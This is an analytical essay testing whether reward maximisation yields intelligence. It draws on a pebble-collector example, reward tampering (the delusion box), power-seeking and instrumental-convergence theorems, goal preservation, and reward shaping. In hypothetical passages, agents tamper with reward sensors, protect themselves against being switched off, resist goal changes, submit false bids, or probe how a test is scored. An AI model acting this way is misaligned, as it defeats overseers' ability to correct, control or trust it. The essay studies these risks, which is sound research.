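A long life isn't enough if the agent discounts later rewards heavily. At a discount of 0.1% per step, a pebble collected after 2,000 steps is worth only about 14% as much as one collected at the start. With this discount, the toolmaker does worse than the agent that never leaves its beach, even in a life of 10,000 steps. Navigation adds only 4 points, because most of its benefit comes after step 3,200.

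A theorem connects the horizon to a specific ability. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that try to reach a goal they are given. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a robot has to either repair a machine, which takes many steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot's choice shows which option it is more likely to complete. An outside observer can present many such choices and use the agent's picks to estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues call these probabilities together a *world model*.

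Suppose that for every goal of up to $n$ successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The error in the observer's estimate $\hat P$ is then at most

$$|\hat P - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with probability one half and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.24 if the agent can handle 11 sub-goals in a row, and at most about 0.07 if it can handle 101. If the agent is only good at goals it must reach with its next action, a second theorem shows that its policy places no useful limit on these probabilities. So competence implies knowledge of how the world works when it extends over long horizons, but not when it is limited to immediate goals.

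The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose at random, and to less general agents. It uses only goals that combine two different sub-goals.

However, the theorem is about an agent that can pursue many goals on request, and the pebble collector has only one goal. The theorem supports the second premise only if maximising that reward also makes the agent competent at a wide range of sub-goals. Silver and colleagues believe it does, but this is the third premise and needs its own argument.

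### Constant rewards

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, as in the robot's corridor. This case is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, where a researcher tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Martin points out in *Lecture6 IRL* that a constant reward explains any behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* makes the same point about a reward of zero everywhere, which is always a possible but uninformative solution.

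It follows that no environment requires intelligence under *every* reward. This argument requires a reward that is constant in all circumstances. If the agent can drown and drowning ends the run, one point per step rewards survival and may require whatever abilities survival requires. With zero points per step, the agent has no reason to do anything, and with minus one, its best policy is to drown as soon as possible.

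### Shortcuts and tampering

A long-lived agent with an unlimited reward may still need few abilities if it can get the points easily. Suppose a sensor counts pebbles as they drop into a box, and the agent can learn in 100 steps to trigger the sensor with its finger once per step. It then earns 9,900 points without collecting a pebble. It no longer needs to navigate or use the tool, although the designer meant to reward the same thing as before.

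In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed this possibility for an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. They place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. The box runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can replace its real reward, a number between 0 and 1, with a constant 1. The agent may not be sure that such a box exists. If it assigns the box a probability of $P$ and would otherwise expect an average reward of $\bar r$ in a world that contains one, then using the box is worth more than $P$. Leaving it alone is worth less than $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

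$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The toolmaker averages 0.15 points per step over its life. At that rate, an agent of this kind would start tampering once it considered the box 54% likely to exist. If it could average 0.9 points per step without tampering, the threshold would rise to 91%.

An agent that tampers with its reward may still need intelligence. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's program. In a simple case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always receives a reward of 0. The original agent receives the maximum reward for exactly as long as its program survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. An agent that tampers with its reward sensor therefore has a reason to protect the sensor, its power supply and itself.

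How much intelligence this requires depends on the threats. It might require almost none on a deserted island with a sturdy counter, but a great deal among people who want to switch the agent off. Ring and Orseau also show that a survival agent can become too cautious to learn. If an action once led to the temporary deletion of its program, the agent may never try it again, even if the action has since become harmless. They describe their results as statements with supporting arguments rather than rigorous theorems, and the agents they analyse could not run on any real computer.

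Some shortcuts also require intelligence. If the counter is in a locked vault, reaching it may take more skill than collecting pebbles. The second premise is therefore in doubt only when the shortcut is easy.

A designer can try to remove the shortcut by rewarding the state of the world instead of the sensor's reading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes computing the agent's utility from its model of the environment. A pebble would then count if the agent's model placed it on the pile, whatever the sensor reported. This requires an accurate model, and therefore knowledge that the pebble counter lacked. The paper warns that an agent with a poor model has simpler problems than tampering. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself.

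### Robust over which rewards?

Some rewards require nothing of the agent, so the claim that intelligence is robust to the choice of reward can apply only to most rewards, not all. What counts as "most" depends on how one weights them.

The pebble world shows how much the weighting matters, even when the environment and the set of possible rewards stay the same. In this version, each possible reward gives 1 point per pebble up to some limit between 1 and 1,500, and the agent's lifetime and the beaches are as in the original example. If every whole-number limit is equally likely, 80% of these rewards require navigation and 37% require the tool. If the limit is instead as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, and so on in proportion, only about 22% require navigation and 6% require the tool.

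Weighting rewards by simplicity, as Legg and Hutter do with environments, would not support the second premise much, because a constant reward has one of the shortest possible descriptions and would receive one of the largest weights.

Silver and colleagues suggest a different set when they refer to the "many pragmatic goals" towards which people or nature might direct intelligence. This set excludes constant rewards and other oddities, which makes the premise more plausible but also harder to test, because someone has to decide which goals are pragmatic. Many useful tasks, such as making one cup of tea, are short and have a clear end. Making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen requires perception and dexterity, but probably not inventing a technology or forming a corporation. The premise may therefore hold for some abilities and fail for others, since nearly every practical goal requires perception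 but far fewer require invention.

Experiments that train language models on random rewards, discussed later, measure what a particular model learns, not what the best policy requires, so they don't settle the question.

### Objections to a single number

Vamplew and colleagues argue that intelligence involves balancing conflicting objectives, and that the reward should therefore be a vector, with one number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had written that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues respond that weighting rules out some good compromises.

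For example, suppose a reckless policy scores 10 for pebbles and 0 for safety, a timid policy scores 0 and 10, and a careful policy scores 4 and 4. If the two weights add up to 1, the careful policy's weighted score is always 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. A designer who prefers the careful policy therefore can't get it with any choice of weights.

One could reply that a single number doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the agent receives the smaller of its two totals at the end of the run, the careful policy scores best. But this approach doesn't work for every preference. Vamplew and colleagues mention *lexicographic* orderings, such as a rule that no number of pebbles can compensate for the slightest loss of safety. Such a rule violates the continuity axiom in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, so no reward of the kind they study can express it.

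This disagreement does not affect the second premise, because a pebble count is already a single number. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and that it can lead agents to develop and use a language. They doubt that it accounts for the full complexity of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust.

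Their argument about changing goals is closer to the second premise. An agent that learns about several components of reward at once can adjust almost immediately when their importance changes, but an agent that has only ever observed a pebble count has no basis for adapting to a different reward. The definition of demand supports their argument, since being prepared for a different reward adds nothing to the return under the present one. Silver and colleagues could reply that one long life in a rich world already requires an agent to switch between many sub-goals. This is a good reply if intelligence means flexibility in pursuing sub-goals, but it doesn't show that a pebble collector would be good at a task unrelated to pebbles.

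Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. An animal has separate drives for food, water, company and relief from pain, and even its salt intake involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and sensors for the concentration of the blood. A region of the brain may convert these into something like a common scale, but the weight each receives depends on whether the animal is hungry or thirsty. A defender of a single numerical reward can answer that the reward function may take hunger and thirst as inputs and adjust the weights accordingly. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a single external reward could develop several internal ones, just as evolution's single objective led to animals with many drives, but they consider it more practical to design the separate objectives directly. This engineering advice is compatible with the second premise.

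### Objections about safety

The pebble collector reminds Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. They also point out that abilities such as bluffing, which Silver and colleagues attribute to the squirrel, can be unacceptable in an artificial agent. A program that trades a household's solar power shouldn't submit false bids, even if they would increase its reward.

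This objection depends on the second premise, since a pebble collector is dangerous only if collecting pebbles requires great ability. In a short 2023 restatement, Vamplew and colleagues say that even if a single reward is enough to produce general intelligence, it is not enough to produce an intelligence aligned with human interests.

The remedies they discuss do bear on the premise, however. One is *satisficing*, which means aiming for a good enough result instead of the largest possible one. The limit of 100 pebbles is an example, and it removed the need for navigation and tools. An unlimited reward over a long life gives an agent the most reason both to become capable and to keep acquiring resources. A designer who limits the reward for safety may therefore also reduce the pressure towards intelligence, unless the limit is hard to reach.

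### The kitchen robot that removes the mess

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) disputes Silver and colleagues' claim that a kitchen robot must develop memory, language and social skills to maximise cleanliness. Glukhov argues that the robot could instead destroy everything that causes mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents.

This objection challenges the second premise, unlike the one about vectors. If throwing away the cups is the easiest way to keep them clean, the robot doesn't need to remember where they are or understand conversations about dinner. It can take a shortcut, like the agent with its finger on the sensor. Removing the people is different, because they would resist, and overcoming their resistance could take planning and an understanding of how people behave. In that case, earning the reward would still require intelligence, but of a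 kind nobody wants in a kitchen robot.

Silver and colleagues could answer that a human inspector would give an empty kitchen a low score. Glukhov anticipates this reply and accepts that a designer can add constraints to the reward or the environment, but he argues that an intelligent person then has to supply them and revise them whenever the household gets a parakeet or a toddler. The robot can't safely learn by trial and error that it must not kill. This is a particular problem for innocuous rewards, because a simple reward may have shortcuts, and each correction makes it less simple and adds more of the designer's knowledge. The pebble passage was meant to show that such careful construction is unnecessary.

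Shortcuts are a more serious problem in some environments than in others. AlphaZero's reward is extremely simple, but under the rules of Go, an agent can win only by playing well. A designer can prevent shortcuts by changing the environment as well as the reward, and in a board game the rules already prevent them. In a kitchen or on a beach, an agent can earn the reward in many more ways, and nobody can list them all in advance.

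Most of Glukhov's other arguments concern different claims. He notes that entrepreneurs and criminals often persist in activities that pay badly, which is evidence about whether people maximise income, not about what a maximiser would need. He also argues that perception has drawbacks as well as benefits. A web-building spider has poor eyesight because, in its surroundings, the drawbacks of better eyes would outweigh the benefits. The definition of demand can account for this by subtracting an ability's drawbacks from the return it brings, if both can be measured in the same units, which Glukhov doubts. He asserts without proof that no agent trained on a single reward could invent an efficient error-correcting code, but this claim is about what learners can discover. He also observes that plants exceed all other organisms in biomass, which raises a question about evolution, namely why most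 living things get by without brains.

One of Glukhov's remaining arguments does limit the second premise. He maintains that literature, philosophy and religion don't reliably bring reward and can leave their creators much worse off. Silver and colleagues expect reward to produce "most if not all" of the abilities that researchers study. A pebble collector that needs helpers would benefit from being persuasive, and perhaps from telling a good story, but it is much harder to see how writing a novel would bring it more pebbles than spending the same time collecting them.

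## Sub-goals that serve many different rewards

According to the third premise, an agent in a rich environment needs similar abilities under different rewards because those rewards share sub-goals. An *instrumental sub-goal* is something worth achieving because it helps the agent reach many final goals. If most of what the agent must do in an environment is achieve such sub-goals, its particular reward matters little.

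### The pebble collector's sub-goals, in order

Silver and colleagues list things that a pebble collector may need but don't say which of them depend on others. Most can be put in order by asking, at each stage, what keeps the agent from collecting more pebbles.

An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects first has to tell round pebbles from other stones. Once it has picked up those within reach, it has to find its way to others. The sea covers the shore for part of each day and moves the pebbles, so an agent that can predict the tides makes fewer wasted trips. It can carry only so much, so it also needs somewhere to store what it has found. This assumes that each pebble counts only once. Otherwise, the agent could keep earning points by dropping and picking up the same one.

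The agent's speed then limits how many pebbles it can collect. Tools can make it faster, but they take wood, metal and energy, so the agent has a reason to gather these as well. Even with good tools, it can work on only one beach at a time unless it can pay or persuade people to help. Collection stops if the agent breaks down or someone switches it off. Staying in operation therefore becomes more valuable as the agent's other abilities improve, because an agent with a fleet of dredgers loses more pebbles by stopping than one that finds a pebble an hour.

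The table compares the pebble reward with two others. One gives a point for every sack of wheat in an inland barn at the end of each year, with no limit on the number of years. The other gives a point for making a single cup of tea, minus a small fraction of a point for every minute it takes.

| Sub-goal of the pebble collector | What it builds on | Does it serve the wheat reward? | Does it serve the tea reward? |
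|---|---|---|---|
| Perceive | Working senses | Yes, with grain and weeds instead of pebbles | Yes |
| Navigate | Perception | Yes | Yes, within one kitchen |
| Predict tides | Perception, memory | No, though weather matters | No |
| Store | Navigation | Yes | No |
| Make tools | Perception, materials | Yes | No, the kettle is already there |
| Gain resources | Navigation, storage, tools | Yes | Only water, tea and heat |
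| Enlist people | Communication, something to offer | Yes | Hardly |
| Keep operating | Energy, repair, avoiding danger | Yes | For a few minutes |

Seven of the eight sub-goals also serve the wheat reward, while the tea reward requires little beyond perception and finding things in a kitchen. The wheat reward resembles the pebble reward because both are for accumulating something over a long time. The farmer and the tea maker could live in the same house, so the difference between them comes from the reward.

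The overlap also looks larger when sub-goals are described in general terms. The pebble collector and the farmer both navigate, but knowing the layout of beaches doesn't help in a wheat field, and an agent that had mastered one job would still have a great deal to learn about the other. Describing a sub-goal more generally makes it fit more rewards, but we then learn less from it about what a particular agent can do.

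### Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists

Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a few years later, listed sub-goals for very intelligent AI systems. According to Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, both expect such a system to want to survive, keep its present desires, improve itself and acquire resources, even if nobody knows what it ultimately wants. Bostrom's list also includes technological advancement.

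Bostrom calls these goals *convergent*. He argues that attaining them would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that such an argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, such as making it more likely to be achieved.

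Bostrom's list omits perception and navigation because he asks what an already intelligent agent would pursue, whereas the third premise concerns what makes intelligence useful in the first place. Cognitive enhancement is the most important item here because if nearly every goal gave an agent a reason to become more intelligent, the choice of reward would hardly matter.

Goal preservation is on Bostrom's list but not in the pebble table. If someone switched a pebble collector's reward to seashells, it would collect fewer pebbles, so it seems to have a reason to resist the switch. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, but Gallow finds some support for Bostrom on this point.

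### A fork in the road

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about the sub-goal of keeping options open.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. If it goes left, it reaches an end state and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches a hub, from which it can move to any one of $n$ end states and stay there. Each end state gives a fixed reward per step, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent's only objective is to maximize its long-run average reward.

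The best of the $n+1$ end states is equally likely to be any of them, and ties have probability zero. Since $n$ of them lie beyond the hub,

$$P(\text{going right is optimal}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With three end states beyond the hub, this probability is 3/4. It is the same for every continuous reward distribution, so the environment's structure determines it. If one of the three end states moves to the left-hand side, so that each side has two, the probability falls to 1/2, even though the rewards still come from the same distribution.

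The hub can also create a demand for a skill. Suppose the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only a skilled agent can open the door to the hub. The skilled agent can choose the best of all four end states and expects 0.8 per step. The unskilled agent can reach only the end state on the left and expects 0.5. The average demand for the skill is therefore 0.3 per step, although for a quarter of the possible rewards the left end state is the best and the skill adds nothing.

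The next table shows variations of the example with uniform rewards. In the last row, the hub gives no reward, and reaching an end state through it takes one extra step.

| Version | What differs | Chance that going right is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| One end state on the left, three beyond the hub | Nothing | 75% |
| Nine beyond the hub | Environment | 90% |
| Two on each side | Environment | 50% |
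| The three beyond the hub always pay the same as one another | Reward | 50% |
| Those beyond the hub pay between 0 and 0.5 | Reward | 37.5% |
| Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's | Reward | 37.5% |

The structure of the environment determines which sub-goals serve many rewards only while the rewards treat all end states alike and the agent is patient. The row with equal payments is important for realistic rewards because they tend to value similar situations similarly. Three nearly identical pebble beaches are worth little more to the collector than one, so counting end states can overstate how much an agent gains by keeping them available.

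### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues don't need to assume that rewards are random. If a reward function makes the end state on the left the best one, swapping that state's reward with that of an end state beyond the hub makes going right optimal. Applying the same swap to two different reward functions gives two different results, so the functions that favour going left can't outnumber those that favour going right.

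For example, suppose the four end states give rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0 in some order. The reward of 10 is on the left in 6 of the 24 possible orders and beyond the hub in the other 18.

Turner and colleagues use this kind of count to define "most". For any reward function, they consider every way of shuffling its values among the states and count each version equally. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, it is strictly better than the alternative under at least as many versions as it is strictly worse. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, shuffling does not change how likely a reward function is, so the action is at least as likely to be strictly better than the alternative as strictly worse.

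Each shuffled version gets the same weight, but people don't choose rewards by shuffling. If half of all designers wanted exactly the end state on the left, going right would be optimal for at most half of their agents. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't favour harmful power-seeking.

### From options to power

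Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state roughly as the best average reward per step an agent can get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then for a patient agent, an end state has a power of 1/2 and a hub leading to three end states has a power of 3/4.

Moving to a state with more power is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the more powerful state is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most rewards. "Agents tend to end up in the part of the environment with more possible end states" is therefore a more accurate summary of the theorem than "agents seek power".

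They apply the theorem to Pac-Man. Running into a ghost leads to a single game-over state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. A patient agent should therefore avoid dying immediately under most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, even though few of these rewards resemble the game's score. Avoiding ghosts takes some ability to detect them and move away, so here a shared sub-goal means that agents with different rewards need the same ability.

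The theorem applies when the environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy. The result about end states also requires the agent to maximise its long-run average reward. For agents that discount future reward, Turner and colleagues need a stricter symmetry, in which the options on one side include an exact copy of those on the other, with the same delays. They expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but caution that real tasks are often partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal.

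Turner and colleagues also consider agents that don't know the best policy. It seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some policy would have you pick the winning ticket. They therefore suggest measuring a limited agent's power by the best policies it knows. On that measure, an agent can gain power by learning about its environment, even if nothing outside it changes. This gives some support to the idea that learning is itself a sub-goal.

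### Worth having and worth pursuing

Gallow objects that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that things like money and technology are useful to have with the stronger claim that they are worth pursuing. The first may be true when the second is false. Being a billionaire would help Gallow reach many ends, but trying to become one would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, the tool in the invented pebble world was always useful to own but not worth building in a short life. The third premise requires the stronger claim, because the need for an ability depends on what the best policy does once all the drawbacks are counted.

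Gallow tests this claim by asking which choices a perfectly rational agent would favour if we knew almost nothing about its desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a random number for how well it satisfies the agent. Counting the possible desires that favour each act doesn't help, because for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one.

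Gallow finds that such an agent is somewhat more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and give it more choices later, but finds no similar bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources.

Such a bias can be weak. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and each outcome's value is drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. The coin toss is the best option about 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each certain outcome, because averaging two values makes a very high one less likely. The agent therefore leans towards certainty, but knowing this helps very little in predicting its next choice.

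Gallow also gives a simple counterexample to the claim that cognitive enhancement is a universal sub-goal. An agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its mind or stockpile resources, because doing either would delay the milk, and the same is true of the tea reward.

These results weaken the third premise if rewards are arbitrary, but the rewards people choose for agents are not. Gallow likewise notes that training an agent for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task than to have some random desire. Many of the rewards people choose are for getting more of something over a long period. Resources and tools are plausible sub-goals for such rewards, but then the reward is part of the explanation.

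### How strong a convergence is needed?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) considers whether instrumental convergence shows that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. He argues that agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Money would help him achieve many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A catastrophe would require agents to pursue power to an extreme degree, and he argues that neither informal arguments nor the theorem of Turner and colleagues shows that they would. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he raises five challenges to leading theorems about power-seeking.

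The third premise doesn't depend on anything so extreme. A squirrel may need memory and planning to store enough nuts for the winter, without trying to control the whole forest. The bank example also doesn't apply directly to the pebble collector, whose reward includes nothing for fairness or the law. Adding them to the reward would rule out some ways of gaining resources and might make understanding people more useful. A broader reward can therefore change which sub-goals are worth pursuing in the same environment.

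Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends convergence. He concludes that the claim about power is at least partly true but may not predict much, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. For example, whether a boat or a quarry gives an agent more power depends on whether it wants fish or pebbles. He considers the claim more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which an ordinary pebble collector doesn't have.

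Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a stronger claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that in complex environments, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues almost any fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot with a randomly generated reward might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

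Here too the exact choice of reward seems to matter little. However, Marklund and colleagues start from settings where maximising an unrelated reward is much worse for people than acting at random, and study how much information about human preferences a designer would have to supply to avoid this. They also take the agent's competence as given, so they don't explain why an agent with a simple reward would become competent.

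### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Knowing how the world works may be another shared sub-goal. The proof by Richens and colleagues shows how to extract such knowledge from the policy of an agent that is competent at many long goals.

Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. An observer asks a robot to push it ten times, returning to the same spot after each push. The robot can aim for the door to open either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and its action shows which it has chosen. If $r$ is 0, 1 or 2, "more than $r$" is more likely. From 3 upwards, "at most $r$" is more likely. The observer tries each value of $r$, sees the robot switch at 3, and can conclude that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36.

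With 100 pushes, a perfect robot switches at 30, which narrows the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306. The observer gets this estimate without looking inside the robot or pushing the door. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise, but longer goals can compensate. Richens and colleagues prove a bound that applies even to an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success. If the agent maintains that standard for goals of 10,001 successive sub-goals, its choices must reveal a probability of one half to within about 0.022.

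The agent may not have learned whether a rare event can happen at all. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent that handles 101 sub-goals at 90% of the best possible success rate has an error bound of about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions. The procedure still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

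### One reward, many choices

A world with 20 states is simple, and the proof doesn't require a complex one. The need for a world model comes from the range and length of the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that this could remove the need for theories in which uncertain resources or complex societies drove the evolution of advanced cognition. They argue that an animal that had to solve simple navigation tasks on its first attempt would need a world model even if it lived alone. This counts against the view that a rich environment mainly drives the emergence of intelligence.

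An agent with a single goal can also do without learning such a model, even over a long horizon. In the robot's corridor, "always roll right" is the best policy whether the wheels slip on one step in ten or on every second step, so an observer couldn't infer how often the wheels slip from the robot's choices, even over a million squares. An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a world model to be competent at them either.

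A varied environment can partly make up for the lack of many goals. Suppose the pebble collector can reach the next beach by a path that takes $L$ minutes or by a rock bridge. Trying the bridge takes 10 minutes and succeeds with probability $P$. If it fails, the agent has to walk the whole path after all. The bridge is faster on average if

$$10 + (1-P)L < L, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad P > \frac{10}{L}$$

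If the path always takes 20 minutes, the agent's choice shows only whether $P$ is above one half. If the tide changes the path's length from day to day and the agent begins to prefer the bridge once the path takes 40 minutes, the agent is acting as if $P$ were one quarter. The reward is one point per pebble throughout, so changes in the environment test the agent in the way that the observer's different goals tested the robot at the door.

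This is the strongest argument for Silver and colleagues' idea that one long, varied life can replace many separate goals. But it supports a narrower conclusion than the theorem does. The collector needs to know about the bridge because the bridge affects how many pebbles it collects, but it doesn't need to know how seagulls react to its shouting unless they get in its way. The agents in the theorem need at least an approximate model of what every action does in every state.

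The two theorems also apply to different environments. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, while the advantage of the hub depends on choices the agent can't undo. If the agent could leave an end state and return to the fork, going left would not permanently remove any of its options, and a very patient agent would have little reason to prefer the right. Neither theorem fully covers the beach example, because the collector can walk back from a poor beach but can't come back from drowning.

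### Serving a sub-goal and representing one

An agent can serve a sub-goal without representing it. A program whose only instruction is "turn right at the fork" keeps three end states available, but it doesn't represent options or power. Turner and colleagues' theorem is about which actions are optimal, so it applies to this program as well as to an agent that compares its options. Richens and colleagues state a similar limit on their own result. They prove that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

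If someone swaps the hub and the single end state, the one-line program still turns right and gets stuck, but an agent that represents its options and notices the swap turns left.

Behaviour can also continue after it has stopped serving the original goal. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Keys had been a means to a reward, but the agent now pursued them whether or not they led to one. We can't tell from its behaviour whether it represented keys as a goal or had only learned to move towards them.

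The same doubt would arise if an agent rewarded only with a test score began to investigate how the test was scored. Knowing how the scorer works could help with almost any test, so the agent might be pursuing that knowledge as a sub-goal, but it might also be repeating a habit that had earned it reward before.

Researchers can get better evidence by looking inside an agent. Richens and colleagues describe researchers who change the part of a network that seems to represent the state of the world, then check whether the agent acts as if the world had changed. The same method could in principle test for a sub-goal. If changing the supposed representation of "reach the hub" sent the agent towards a different place by a sensible route, that representation would partly control where the agent goes.

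Demand is defined only by behaviour, so a habit is as good as planning if it earns the same return. Silver and colleagues also allow an agent either to improve its policy directly or to break the problem into parts, such as learning a model and planning. But a habit of walking to pebble beaches helps little when the agent suddenly has to find wheat. An agent that can represent a place as a goal and plan a route to it could use the same ability for either reward.

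## Whether a learner finds the behaviour the environment demands

The fourth premise, that a capable learner will find what the environment demands, needs its own test. An environment may severely penalise a learner for lacking an ability and still give it no way to discover that ability. *Learnability* is whether a given learner, with given data and computing power, finds the behaviour the environment demands.

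### Twenty turns in a row

A robot turns left or right at each of twenty junctions. One sequence of turns leads to a pebble worth 1 point, and every other sequence leads to an empty room. The correct sequence is the same on every attempt, and the robot can count the junctions, but nothing along the way shows whether a turn was correct.

There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences, so a robot that turns at random needs that many attempts on average to find the pebble. Until then, every attempt earns 0, and the rewards don't favour one turn over another. Keeping a list of failed sequences and never repeating one would only halve the average number of attempts. Ten more junctions would multiply that number by about a thousand.

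The best policy is a list of twenty turns, and it earns 1 point. A random policy earns less than a millionth of a point on average. If the pebble were worth 1,000 points, the demand for knowing the turns would be a thousand times larger, but a robot that had never reached the pebble would still have received only zero rewards.

Silver and colleagues argue that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to improve its reward, it must eventually acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly demands. The corridor does not meet this condition. The agent earns no more reward for nineteen right turns than for none, so no small adjustment improves its reward until it gets the whole sequence correct.

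### Rewards along the way

Designers often handle such tasks with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make learning easier. The extra rewards can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 points at its destination. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the destination, a step forwards and a step back together earn $2 - 1 = 1$ point. The rider can repeat this forever and eventually collect more than the destination is worth. In an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist similarly rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

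There is a way to add rewards without this risk. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, to every state $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step. Over a run of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

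$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. On the bicycle, a step back now takes away the 3 points the rider gained from the step forwards.

Ng and colleagues also prove that a designer who knows nothing more about the environment can't rely on any other kind of added reward, because in some environments it would make a worse policy look best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies.

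In the corridor, let the potential be $k/20$ after $k$ right turns without a mistake, and zero after any mistake and at the end of the run, with no discounting. Each right turn then earns 0.05 points, including the last one, where the robot gains 1 point for the pebble and loses the 0.95 it has accumulated. On the first wrong turn, the robot loses everything it has earned so far, and later turns earn nothing. The totals are unchanged, at 1 point for a perfect run and 0 for any other.

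The robot can now learn quickly by repeating each turn that earned 0.05 and, after the first turn that didn't, trying the other direction there on its next attempt. It makes at most one mistake per junction, so it reaches the pebble by the 21st attempt at the latest. Both reward functions demand the same behaviour, but the robot needs about a million attempts to learn it with one and at most 21 with the other. The choice of reward can therefore greatly affect how easily a learner finds the demanded behaviour, even when it has very little effect on what that behaviour is.

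Whether the added rewards help also depends on how the robot learns. They help a robot that learns from each reward as it arrives, but not one that learns only from its total for each run, because the added rewards don't change that total.

Designing them also takes knowledge of the task. The designer needed to know all twenty turns to write down the potential. According to Klassen, learning would be easy if the potential equalled the best return obtainable from each state, but anyone who knew those returns would already have solved most of the problem. A rough estimate can be enough, though. Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential for a robot crossing a grid, where 80% of its moves go in the intended direction. This potential requires knowing where the goal is, but not the best move in every square.

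With such additions, a pebble reward is no longer innocuous, because it contains the designer's knowledge. That knowledge could equally well go into the learner. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as starting the learner with estimates of future reward based on the potential. An experimenter who credits the reward with faster learning could therefore have produced the same improvement by changing the learner's initial estimates.

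### When random behaviour is enough

Most learning programs explore partly at random, which has almost no chance of succeeding in the twenty-junction corridor. Yet such programs have mastered games that take far more steps. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, try to explain the difference.

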